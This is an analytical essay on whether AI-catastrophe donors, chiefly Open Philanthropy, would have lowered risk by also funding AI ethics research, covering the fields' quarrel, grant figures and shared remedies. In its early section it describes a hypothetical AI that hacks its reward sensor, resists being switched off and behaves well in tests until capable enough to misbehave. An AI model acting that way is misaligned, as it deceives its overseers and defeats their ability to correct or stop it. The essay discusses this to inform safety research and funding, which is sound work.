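# Whether Funding AI Ethics Research Would Have Reduced Catastrophic AI Risk

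## What does it mean to ask whether this funding would have reduced risk?

Around 2015, a few donors began funding work that might keep artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, meaning mass death, an irreversible loss of human control, or harm on a similar scale. The main one was Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. These donors funded technical research and some policy work, but gave little to research on the harm that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance, and errors for which no one is held accountable.

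Some people think donors trying to prevent an AI catastrophe would have reduced the risk more by also funding AI ethics research. They argue that the two groups of researchers would have formed a stronger political coalition, governments would have regulated AI earlier, and developers would have better ways of testing their systems. Others reply that the extra grants would have taken money from the work aimed most directly at preventing catastrophe. No study has tested which side is right.

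### Two fields and a quarrel

AI ethics research covers harms from AI already in use and remedies for them. AI safety research aims to prevent severe accidents, misuse or loss of control involving advanced AI. One part of it, technical alignment research, tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. The names don't make this difference clear. Häggström (2024) recounts in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who took leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, had believed only months earlier that the two terms were more or less synonyms.

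In 2016 the journalist Julia Angwin and colleagues reported that software used to score American defendants on how likely they are to offend again was biased against black people. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote about the case in the *New York Times* that year, and it became a standard example of the problems AI ethics research addresses. The harm was already happening, investigators could check it against records, and the possible remedies were fairly plain: correct the scores, let defendants contest them, or stop using them.

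The safety project starts from a machine that did not yet exist. A reinforcement learning system learns to maximise a numerical reward; for DeepMind's Atari-playing program, the reward was the game score. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy (Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*) asked what a far more capable system might do outside a video game. It could tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, so that the sensor always shows the maximum, and then keep anyone from switching it off for as long as possible. Formally, that solves the problem its designers set. It might also pass every test beforehand, because the trick stays out of reach until the system is capable enough to find it. The research task is to design a learner that pursues the real goal and not the signal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda from the same year, put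 this problem, "reward hacking", beside four others, which Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, list: harmful side effects, human oversight of ever more capable systems, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. (In both projects a number stands in badly for what people want, a resemblance that some writers think runs deep.)

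The two fields were at odds before their public dispute in 2023. Crawford's 2016 article called worry about superintelligent machines a distraction from real problems, a passage that Baum (2018) quotes as typical in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. In August 2022 the Vox article *AI poses present risks and future ones* (2022) described two camps that "sometimes stridently dislike each other", and that November Aaronson told an audience in Austin that they "despise each other". In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe how researchers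 who worked on present harms attacked the letter for dwelling on speculative dangers while the industry was already hurting people. Another open letter, on existential risk, and a *Nature* editorial against talk of AI doomsday followed that spring. Häggström had expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. He places himself mostly on the safety side, which may have affected his judgment.

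Publication records also show a separation between AI ethics and AI safety, but the headline figures overstate it. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links stayed within one community. They sorted papers by keyword, though, and by that method 51% of authors with at least two papers had work that used vocabulary from both fields. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to grade how far 3,555 papers engage with the other field, and classed 95.4% of them as "disengagement" and only 32 papers as "radical confrontation". The "disengagement" category would probably include a paper on fairness in lending that has no reason to mention alignment. Donors would mostly have had to overcome mutual neglect, at least among people who write papers.

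### The question, made exact

Let P(actual) be the probability of an AI catastrophe given the grants donors made, and P(joint) the probability if they had also funded AI ethics research. The claim that this funding would have reduced risk means that P(joint) is smaller than P(actual). Whether that is believable depends on details the claim leaves out.

This section considers funding from donors whose AI giving aims mainly at preventing catastrophe. Their identity matters for some benefits but not others. A better test for AI systems would be equally useful whoever paid for it, but funding could only have improved ethics researchers' view of the safety community if it came from that community's own donors. The same grant from a government could have improved testing without helping to build a coalition between the two groups.

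What a grant could have done depends on when the funding started. In 2015 AI ethics barely existed as an organised field; Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh date its two main conferences to 2018. A donor who arrived in 2015 could have helped to build the field, and could have known its leading people for years before anyone asked them to sign a statement. By 2023 the field had its own institutions and many of its members had a low opinion of the donors, so a sudden offer of money could easily have looked like an attempt to buy off critics, though politicians were paying attention by then.

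The term "ethics research" is also too broad. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, proposed replacing the usual split between near-term and long-term work with four scales: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. A study can be near-term on one scale and long-term on another. For example, today's algorithms might entrench inequality permanently. Donors who feared catastrophe would be unlikely to have picked ethics projects at random. Karnofsky named the misuse of surveillance and drones as nearer-term questions that could serve as "jumping-off points" for thinking about transformative AI, so joint funding would probably have favoured research on state surveillance over research on bias in hiring. It would then also have earned less goodwill from the researchers it passed over.

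The answer also depends on what the grants would have replaced. With new money, the donors' total spending on AI rises, and the ethics grants come out of other causes or unspent funds. With moved money, they come out of AI safety research. Most of the dispute over dilution depends on this distinction, but it is not quite clean, because grantmaking takes time as well as money. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that Open Philanthropy was short on capacity relative to funding, and that senior staff time was scarcer than money. A grantmaker in that position that takes on a second field has less staff time for the first, even if the first field's funding stays the same.

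The question has four versions, depending on whether the funding starts in 2015 or 2023 and whether the money is new or taken from alignment grants. New money starting in 2015 is the most favorable version for joint funding, because the research has time to mature and no alignment grant is lost. The least favorable is money taken from alignment starting in 2023. Someone can consistently accept the claim in one version and reject it in another, and much of the disagreement seems to come from people who have different versions in mind.

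The early advocates of reconciliation were mostly arguing for cooperation between researchers. Baum wanted people who care about AI's effects on society, near or distant, to unite against indifference to those effects. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, came closest to the funding claim when they urged people worried about the long term to pay attention to the short term, since near-term policies and collaborations could significantly affect long-term outcomes. Prunkl and Whittlestone hoped that clearer language would help people collaborate. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy without resolving their deeper disagreements. One can accept all of these arguments and still doubt that a different set of grants in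 2015 would have made catastrophe less likely.

### From a grant to a lower risk

The political argument has the most steps. A donor funds ethics researchers, who become stronger and better disposed towards the safety community. The two groups campaign for the same measures, and lawmakers who would have ignored either group alone adopt them. The measures bind the companies that build the most advanced systems, and make catastrophe less likely. Stix and Maas take it as a working assumption that a community has far more influence on policy as a united front than as scattered subgroups. That may well be right, but the argument could fail earlier, because a grant may not improve researchers' view of the safety community. They can accept the money and keep their opinion of the donor, or turn it down. The funding could even have backfired by amplifying calls for the safety community to leave the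 debate, if calls for the other side to leave come mostly from the ethics camp.

Funding might have reduced risk by bringing regulation earlier, even if the people involved did not get along. Grants would pay researchers to document harms and draft remedies, which would give legislators evidence and workable text sooner, so a law would pass sooner. The law would then have to cover catastrophic risks, or at least create a regulator whose powers governments could later extend, and somebody would have to enforce it. It seems doubtful that the law would cover those risks. Stix and Maas credit publicised incidents of discrimination, opacity and surveillance with real shifts in policy, but their examples include an act on AI in video job interviews and a Californian law that makes bots identify themselves. A company could comply with both and still lose control of a powerful system. Regulation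 can also come too early. Karnofsky, the donor who would have had to finance this work, thought in 2016 that regulating AI at that point would probably be "unhelpful or even counterproductive", because it might slow beneficial systems or drive research underground or abroad.

The argument about testing is that ethics research could have improved the methods used to evaluate AI systems. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves so that people can judge its risks, and it has construct validity if it measures the property it is meant to measure. For grants to ethics researchers to have reduced catastrophic risk this way, the improved methods would have had to carry over from, say, biased hiring software to dangerous abilities. Developers or governments would have had to adopt them, the new tests would have had to expose a danger that existing ones miss, and someone with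 the authority to stop a release would have had to act on the result. Karnofsky's sensor-tampering system is a hard case for this argument because it behaves well until it is capable enough to misbehave.

The dilution objection also depends on a chain of steps, though its defenders don't always treat it that way. First, a donor must move money or staff time to ethics, so that an alignment project loses its grant. Second, other funders must fail to replace that grant; the extent to which they would have funded the project anyway is its replaceability. Third, useful research must fall, by an amount that depends on its elasticity, the percentage change in useful research that follows from a one per cent change in funding. Fourth, the lost research must have been work that would have succeeded and that developers would have adopted. If the field was shorter of good people than of money, elasticity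 is low and the harm is small. If the ethics money was new and took none of the donor's staff time, the objection doesn't apply.

If funding reduces risk only through a chain of five steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). These figures are invented, but they show how an argument can sound reasonable at every step and still be unlikely overall. The same is true of the argument that funding would increase risk through dilution. A 17 per cent chance can still be worth a lot if the effect at the end is large. The three gains also overlap. If a law passes early because of a stronger coalition, counting it once as an earlier law and again as a benefit of the coalition counts the same gain twice.

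### What could count as evidence

We can't observe what would have happened if funders had made different grants in 2015, so the next best evidence comes from similar cases. Stix and Maas offer three from other technologies. Nanotechnology researchers fell into a public feud in the early 2000s and, in Stix and Maas's view, lost a chance to shape policy. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on shared standards for recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the 1972 treaty that limited those systems. The cases suggest that unity among researchers helps, but Stix and Maas chose them to illustrate that point, and none involves a donor who funded two rival fields.

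A closer match is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grant recommendations go to the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, a long-standing supporter of work on AI catastrophe. It added special tracks for "fairness" and "freedom" in 2024, according to its *Freedom and Fairness Tracks General Information*. So a catastrophic-risk donor can do something like joint funding. But evaluators in every track consider all eligible applications, and nothing reserves the fairness money for AI ethics researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who argue for closer work between the fields, were evaluators in the fairness track, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Because the tracks opened in 2024, they provide little evidence about what would have happened if such funding had started in 2015.

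Donors' stated plans also show how much of history would have to be different for joint funding to have happened. Karnofsky's 2016 post put less weight on AI's effects on jobs and inequality because such harms would probably develop gradually and leave time to respond, were less extreme, and were somewhat less neglected. He added that this "could easily change". An earlier Coefficient Giving write-up, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listed research in law and ethics among the things a philanthropist might fund, but only as it related to advanced AI, and said that its staff had not closely examined social issues such as job loss. Joint funding was therefore not close to happening in 2015, since it would have required a donor with different beliefs about where the danger lay. Such a donor might have done other things differently too.

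Timing can rule out some claims that funding reduced risk. A grant in 2023 cannot have hastened a law that legislators had already drafted, and a research field that takes five years to grow cannot help with a decision two years away. The size of any remaining effect depends on other funders. If foundations and universities were already paying for ethics research, an extra grant would have added less. In 2016 Karnofsky knew of no private funder of AI risk work on a scale similar to Elon Musk's, which suggests that safety projects that lost a grant then would have struggled to find another.

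Experiments can test single steps. Häggström cites two early attempts to find out whether attention to AI safety crowds out AI ethics. One tracked attention and resources for ethics after the open letters of 2023 and found that they rose, but too much else was happening to say why. The other, an experiment, found that people who had first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling problems of AI ethics. Both studies concern the effect of public attention to safety on ethics, whereas the case for joint funding depends on an effect of money, mostly from ethics to safety.

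None of this evidence can show how much the funding would have reduced the probability of catastrophe. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a handbook chapter on these donors, notes that the harms they fear may only appear in the future, so they get little useful feedback on which strategies work. With care, one can estimate how a grant might have changed laws, tests, papers and alliances, because these leave records. In all four chains, any estimate of how much those changes would have lowered the probability of catastrophe rests on judgement.

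## How much money was there, and could it have gone to both?

Most of the money that catastrophic-risk donors have spent on AI comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, holds much of their fortune, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, recommends almost all of its grants. Whether both fields could have been funded therefore depended mostly on the couple's budget. Their AI budget was small in the early years, when joint funding would have had the most time to work, and is now very large.

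### What the catastrophic-risk donors spent

The couple gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute around 2015 and $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, in 2017, according to Forbes India. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million. They put Open Philanthropy's grants for AI risk at $330 million in total by 2023, or about $40 million a year over the eight years from 2016.

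Much of this early money paid for policy work. According to the Politico investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. If the $330 million includes both grants, CSET and OpenAI together account for 38 per cent of it. Because Open Philanthropy was making a few very large grants, one or two different decisions could have led to joint funding without a reform of the whole programme.

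The figures are better from 2024 on. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, put 2024 commitments to technical safety research at roughly $50 million, and said the technical team had spent about $25 million on benchmarks, which are standard tasks for measuring what AI agents can do. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) revised the 2024 figure to $46 million and gave $157 million for 2025. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a wider total for technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and starting organisations) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organisation expects that total to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than Campos and Schiff's total for all years to 2023. If the wider total includes the technical grants, their share of it rose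 from 27 per cent in 2024 to 45 per cent in 2025.

The wider total of $168 million may leave out many policy grants. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety, several times the $168 million. Other donors can hardly explain the whole gap, so the $168 million probably leaves out policy work, or the climate comparison uses a much looser definition of AI safety. Either way, the donor may have had more AI money to move than the published totals suggest.

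The other catastrophic-risk donors are smaller than Coefficient Giving. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives best guesses for 2025 of $60 million moved by the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, $35 million by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $30 million by the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic. With a few smaller funds, these donors' total is around $150 million, though some grants appear twice in the digest. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years the usual source of money for individual researchers, has given just under $35 million since 2017, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, in more than 820 grants averaging about $43,000.

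The digest's forecast for 2026 is $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and model safety, but also AI's impact on young people, which is a present harm.

### What others gave to AI ethics

Money for AI ethics came from a different set of donors. In 2017 LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman put $10 million into the new Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, according to Observer. The eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and several foundations also contributed. The fund backed research on bias, accountability and developing AI in the public interest. In the same year, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI alone.

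In November 2023 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Open Society and Omidyar Network, announced that they would put at least $200 million into "responsible" AI. Beasley (2023), in *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*, also reported that the foundations had already invested $200 million between them and had not said how much they would add. It is safer to read much or all of the announced sum as past spending. If so, the totals to 2023 were closer than the dispute between the fields suggests, with $330 million from the main catastrophic-risk donor and $200 million from the ten foundations.

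But that comparison overstates the funding for ethics, because only one of the foundations' five priorities, holding AI companies accountable for bias, closely matches AI ethics research. The others included protecting elections and encouraging companies to build AI that improves people's lives.

The same difficulty affects the largest commitment, Humanity AI, which ten foundations launched in October 2025. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) puts it at $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. Six of the ten members listed in Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025) had also belonged to the 2023 group: Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar, Packard, Kapor and Mozilla. According to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future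 for AI*, the members support the arts, labour, democracy, education and security. A theatre project about AI might therefore qualify, and how much will reach researchers who study bias or surveillance is unknown.

Even if one counts all of it, the gap between the two sides has become very wide. In 2025 catastrophic-risk donors spent around $500 million, compared with Humanity AI's yearly average of $100 million. In 2026 the ratio will be well over ten to one if the forecasts hold. But philanthropy is only part of each field's income. Universities, governments and companies employ people in both, and Campos and Schiff describe a wave of new ethics jobs in the public and private sectors. Foundation totals therefore understate the size of both fields, and for safety research they leave out the companies' own teams.

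### Moving a share of the money

The table shows how many millions of dollars Coefficient Giving would have moved to AI ethics research if it had redirected 5, 20 or 50 per cent of one year's AI funding.

| Year | AI total | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average year to 2023 | about 40 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| 2024 | 168 | 8 | 34 | 84 |
| 2025 | 351 | 18 | 70 | 176 |
| 2026 (expected) | 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 500 |

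Shifting 5 per cent of the 2025 total would have added about a sixth to Humanity AI's yearly average. Shifting 20 per cent would have added 70 per cent, and shifting half would have nearly tripled it. The effect on AI ethics research itself could have been much larger. If a quarter of Humanity AI's money goes to such research (an invented figure), the 20 per cent shift would have raised the yearly sum from $25 million to $95 million. Half of the expected 2026 total would match Humanity AI's whole five-year commitment in a single year, and it is hard to believe that the ethics field could spend that much well.

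How much technical safety research would have lost depends on which grants the donor cut. If the donor had cut every kind of grant equally, technical research would have lost the same 5, 20 or 50 per cent as everything else. If the donor had protected security and training and taken everything from technical grants, a 5 per cent shift in 2025 would have cut technical funding by 11 per cent, and a 20 per cent shift would have cut it by 45 per cent. A 50 per cent shift would have been impossible, because it required $176 million and the whole technical budget was $157 million. In 2024, taking a 20 per cent shift entirely from technical grants would have removed $34 million of their $46 million. Such losses would not necessarily have slowed the research, since the field may have lacked people more than money.

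The early years look different because both fields were so small. Moving 20 per cent of $330 million would have given ethics about $66 million by 2023, adding a third to what the ten foundations said they had invested. Small early grants can also have large effects. Coefficient Giving's best example is the safety training programme now called MATS, which got its first grant of $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 people per cohort, several times a year, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

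A similar programme for people who audit algorithms might have grown in the same way. But the donor picked out MATS after it had succeeded, and the letter that describes it also says that many early grants felt "highly speculative". A fair estimate for ethics would have to include in its average the side projects that never grew.

### How other funders would have reacted

A grant adds less to a field if other funders respond by spending less there. Let *x* be the catastrophic-risk donor's grant to ethics, and *r* the share of it that other funders offset by cutting their own spending on the same work. The field then gains *x*(1 − *r*). If foundations like Ford and MacArthur withdraw a dollar for each new dollar, *r* is 1 and the field gains nothing. If they don't change their spending, *r* is 0 and the field gains the full grant. If they match the grant, *r* is −1 and the field gains twice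 the grant. For the $70 million shift in 2025, ethics would gain $35 million if *r* were 0.5 and $140 million with full matching.

Large-scale withdrawal seems unlikely. A funder that tries to equalise the value of its last dollar across causes would pull back when a newcomer arrives, because the newcomer funds the best remaining projects. Coefficient Giving describes its own traditional approach in roughly these terms. But the Ford Foundation mostly gives its AI grantees general operating support that lasts several years, according to Beasley, so it couldn't withdraw quickly. It also wanted more funders to join. A spokesperson said that the 2023 group was "not a closed circle", though a foundation would be expected to say that at a launch. Omidyar's giving is perhaps better evidence. He or his network took part in 2017, 2023 and 2025, so the arrival of other funders probably wouldn't have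 made him leave.

In special cases, money from one donor can bring in money from another. Coefficient Giving says many of its leading grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any one source, so $1 from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about $1 more. A new donor could have done the same for an ethics group that relied too heavily on Ford.

The organisation has also brought other donors into a neglected cause. Berger reports that its Lead Exposure Action Fund, which fights lead poisoning in poorer countries, raised $104 million from donors including the Gates Foundation and more than doubled philanthropic spending on the problem in those countries. But experts on lead poisoning didn't resent the organisation as those in AI ethics did, and a joint fund with Ford would have required the two funders to agree on what AI ethics is for.

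The foundations would most likely have kept giving as before, though they might have withdrawn some money from groups that couldn't grow fast enough to use both grants. That puts *r* a little above zero. It may have been higher in 2016 or 2017, when there were so few groups that any new funder would have been supporting the same ones as existing funders. There is no case to test this against, because no large catastrophic-risk donor entered the ethics field at scale.

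The same formula applies to the safety grants that would have disappeared, but other donors seem unlikely to have replaced much of that money. Coefficient Giving says that it and Good Ventures provide "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy. To replace a $70 million cut in 2025, the other catastrophic-risk donors would have had to increase their spending by nearly half. Other donors did provide some replacement funding when Open Philanthropy was slow to expand technical grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools several donors' money, was already paying for such work, but it has raised only about $30 million in three years. Replacement would be easier in 2026 if Longview and the OpenAI Foundation spend the amounts forecast in the digest.

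Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI shows how much can depend on the particular grant. Campos and Schiff describe the dispute over it. Critics say the money helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up AI development, which in their view raised the risk. Defenders reply that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money from someone else, slightly earlier than planned, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over the company's attention to safety.

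If the critics are right, moving the grant to ethics would have reduced risk even if the ethics research had been useless. If the defenders are right that other money would have replaced the grant, moving it would have been a real loss only if the influence that came with it mattered. So the way to fund both with the least loss may have been to redirect the largest early grant made to a laboratory, rather than to trim many small grants to researchers.

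### Was there room for a second field?

The couple could afford both. According to Forbes India, by late 2025 Moskovitz had about $11 billion and Good Ventures held roughly $10 billion more. They want to give away the vast majority of it. The 20 per cent shift in 2025 would have been a third of one per cent of that wealth.

Annual budgets are more limited than total wealth. Coefficient Giving says that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions" between its causes, so a new ethics programme would have taken money from another cause, though not necessarily from AI safety. In 2024, the organisation directed $87 million to charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, for work such as preventing malaria and vaccinating children. Cutting those grants would not have made an AI catastrophe more likely, so using them to fund ethics research would have had the same effect on catastrophic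 risk as new money. But the donor would have had to believe that a study of biased software did more good than preventing malaria, and a donor who compares causes in that way understandably did not.

A serious programme need not have been large. When Open Philanthropy decided to work on economic growth in poorer countries, it looked for one programme officer to direct at least $30 million over three years. An ethics programme of that size, $10 million a year, would have equalled 6 per cent of the AI total in 2024, 3 per cent in 2025, and a quarter in an average year before 2023. Money could have done the most in those early years, but a full programme would also have taken the largest share of the AI budget then, unless the money came from elsewhere.

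Staff time may have been a harder limit. Coefficient Giving said in 2026 that it was still "capacity-constrained" and that staff time was the main thing stopping it from doing more, much as Karnofsky had said ten years earlier. Berger blames the slow technical spending of 2024 partly on difficulty hiring senior people, including a failed search for someone to lead the work. An ethics programme would not have competed for the same candidates, since it would have hired lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists who work on fairness, but it would still have taken the attention of the few people who approve strategy.

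In June 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals, worth $10–30 million in all, on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). The call covers both risks and benefits, and funds policy development as well as research. The organisation is thus offering money for work on AI's ordinary effects while its safety budget roughly triples, though the call isn't a programme on bias or surveillance. The sum is 1 to 3 per cent of what it expects to commit to AI safety this year.

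Money may soon be even less scarce. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. That projection weakens the case against funding both from now on, but it has no bearing on whether both could have been funded in 2015.

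### Who would have offered the money, and who would have taken it?

Open Philanthropy did not require its grantees to share its fears. In 2023 its spokesperson, Mike Levine, told Politico that it funded many AI policy grantees "who don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen describe disagreement among grantees as a feature of the early programme. They mention that two groups funded by Open Philanthropy reached opposite conclusions about whether language models help people make biological weapons. Some CSET researchers also emphasise the present harms of AI.

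This shows tolerance of different views about catastrophe, but not a willingness to pay people to work on something else. Berger and Oehlsen also say they "often feel that proposed regulation targeting smaller-scale harms is overly restrictive". Many ethics researchers want that kind of regulation. The donor might well have funded research on audits and surveillance but refused to fund campaigns.

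In the 2023 Politico investigation, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, compared Open Philanthropy's network to the influence operation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and said that "planting various people in various places" was part of the strategy. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the donor's focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias and misinformation. Some people with these views would probably have turned down a grant or faced pressure from colleagues to do so. But neither Venkatasubramanian nor Raji was responding to an offer of money, and the article describes no refusal. Raji also thought that the loose alliance of civil rights groups on her side was badly outmatched by the money behind the safety network, and organisations in that position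 rarely reject funding lightly.

Some recipients would have been more willing than others to take the money. A university laboratory with many funders could have accepted it with little harm to its reputation. An advocacy group whose members distrust Silicon Valley billionaires would have risked more because, as Coefficient Giving itself argues about policy work, a group's sources of funding affect its standing with the people it wants to persuade. The donor could have given through an intermediary, and researchers might have accepted a grant from such a body more readily. Humanity AI's $500,000 grant to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together, shows that bodies of this kind can take money meant for accountability.

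## Do present harms and catastrophic risks share causes and remedies?

Even if ethics researchers had taken the money and done good work with it, that work would have made catastrophe less likely only if some of it also applied to catastrophic risks. A coalition between ethics researchers and people focused on catastrophe needs measures that both groups want, and an early law or a better testing method has to apply to dangerous systems as well as biased software. If the two sets of problems had nothing in common, the only remaining gain would be whatever the groups could win by trading support for each other's laws.

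Two harms can share a cause without sharing a remedy. Burning coal causes both soot pollution and global warming, but a chimney filter catches the soot and lets the carbon dioxide through. Harms with different causes can also share a remedy, as a smoke alarm helps against both arson and bad wiring. The political and legal gains depend mostly on shared remedies, yet many who argue for overlap point to a common cause, and often infer common remedies from it with little further argument.

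### The case for a common cause

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science policy office, called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate. They argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the current and future dangers of advanced AI. Data & Society, a research institute that favours this view, states in its reading list *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) that how safely a technology works always depends on its design together with the organisations, labour, customs and power around it.

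When software scores defendants, the harm done by a wrong score depends on whether the judge has the time and authority to overrule it. Likewise, if a laboratory's staff find a dangerous behaviour in a model a week before its release, the outcome depends on who can stop the release and what they would lose by doing so. Both harms can go unprevented when a company is under commercial pressure and no outsider has the right to inspect its work. Lazar and Nelson pointed out that large AI companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems even as they claimed to be investing heavily in safety.

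This shows that institutions matter to both problems, but not that the same institutions would solve both. An alignment technique won't prevent harm if no one is required to use it, and a regulator with strong powers but no way to recognise a dangerous system will ban too much or too little.

Safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, quoted by Data & Society, argues that failing to prevent today's harms, such as algorithmic discrimination, leaves us "ill-prepared" to control larger ones. That seems right about skills and legal powers, since a regulator that can't get records from a maker of hiring software is unlikely to get them from a leading AI laboratory. Her argument is less convincing about political will, because governments often tolerate discrimination and might act much faster against a threat of mass death.

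Some advocates of a broad coalition trace both kinds of harm to the power of a few AI companies. They argue that any system, crude or superintelligent, can hurt people only after someone builds it and puts it in charge of something, and that a handful of companies make those decisions for everyone with little outside control. On this view, the public should restrict these companies' research as well as their releases, whether today's systems are unreliable text generators or the forerunners of something that could outwit people.

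The argument fits a laboratory accident better than it fits a criminal who downloads a model and runs it at home. It also leaves out the size of the danger. If catastrophe is not a real prospect, the benefits of AI may outweigh its harms, and the case for stopping research becomes much weaker. People who distrust the companies can also disagree about who should have a powerful model. Someone who fears corporate power may want it to be widely available, while someone who fears a home-made pathogen wants very few people to have it. Some of the work that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh review defends models that anyone can download, because users then depend less on one company's plans. Safety researchers study such models mainly for how people could misuse them.

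A mathematical result makes the common cause more precise. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe how Dylan Hadfield-Mennell of MIT presented it to a meeting of both fields at Stanford. When a machine's objective includes only some of the things a person cares about, the machine takes resources from the others. Hadfield-Mennell and Simon Zhuang proved that, under mild assumptions, the outcome eventually becomes arbitrarily bad for the person the machine was supposed to serve.

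An invented example shows how. Suppose a person's welfare is ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*, where the three quantities must add up to 9. The logarithms mean that each extra unit adds less than the last, and that having almost none of any quantity is terrible. The best split is 3 each, which gives a welfare of 3.30. If the machine maximises only ln *a* + ln *b*, it moves the split towards 4.5, 4.5 and 0. Its reported score rises from 2.20 to 3.01, while the person's welfare falls without limit as *c* approaches 0.

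Hadfield-Mennell then applied the same mathematics to a case where *a*, *b* and *c* matter to three different people and the objective leaves out the third. The machine makes that person worse off, rather than just failing to benefit them. The original interpretation is a standard safety worry, and this one is a standard ethics complaint. Members of the audience objected that real features are seldom independent, and if *c* tends to rise with *a*, the third person may do well. The remedies also differ in practice. Ethics researchers can often find out which group a system left out and include it, but nobody knows how to write down everything that a very powerful system would need to respect.

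Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes the most direct case that present harms could grow into a catastrophe. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which society can't recover. She contrasts this with the usual "decisive" picture, in which a superintelligent system causes one abrupt, irreversible event.

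Her example is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals control networks of hijacked household devices, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news can't agree on what to do, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have recovered from the same attack.

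Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's societies are far more interdependent, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The objection is also much weaker if catastrophe includes mass death as well as extinction. She answers the complaint that nobody could track so many interacting harms by arguing that their complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. This is a reasonable research plan, but it doesn't give the hypothesis a probability. She sees no inherent reason to think it less plausible than the decisive hypothesis, and proposes computer simulations to develop it further.

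Even if she is right, much ethics research would do little against this kind of collapse. She acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications, and her scenario depends far more on manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and economic upheaval than on unfair hiring. The trigger is a cyberattack, which safety researchers already study as misuse.

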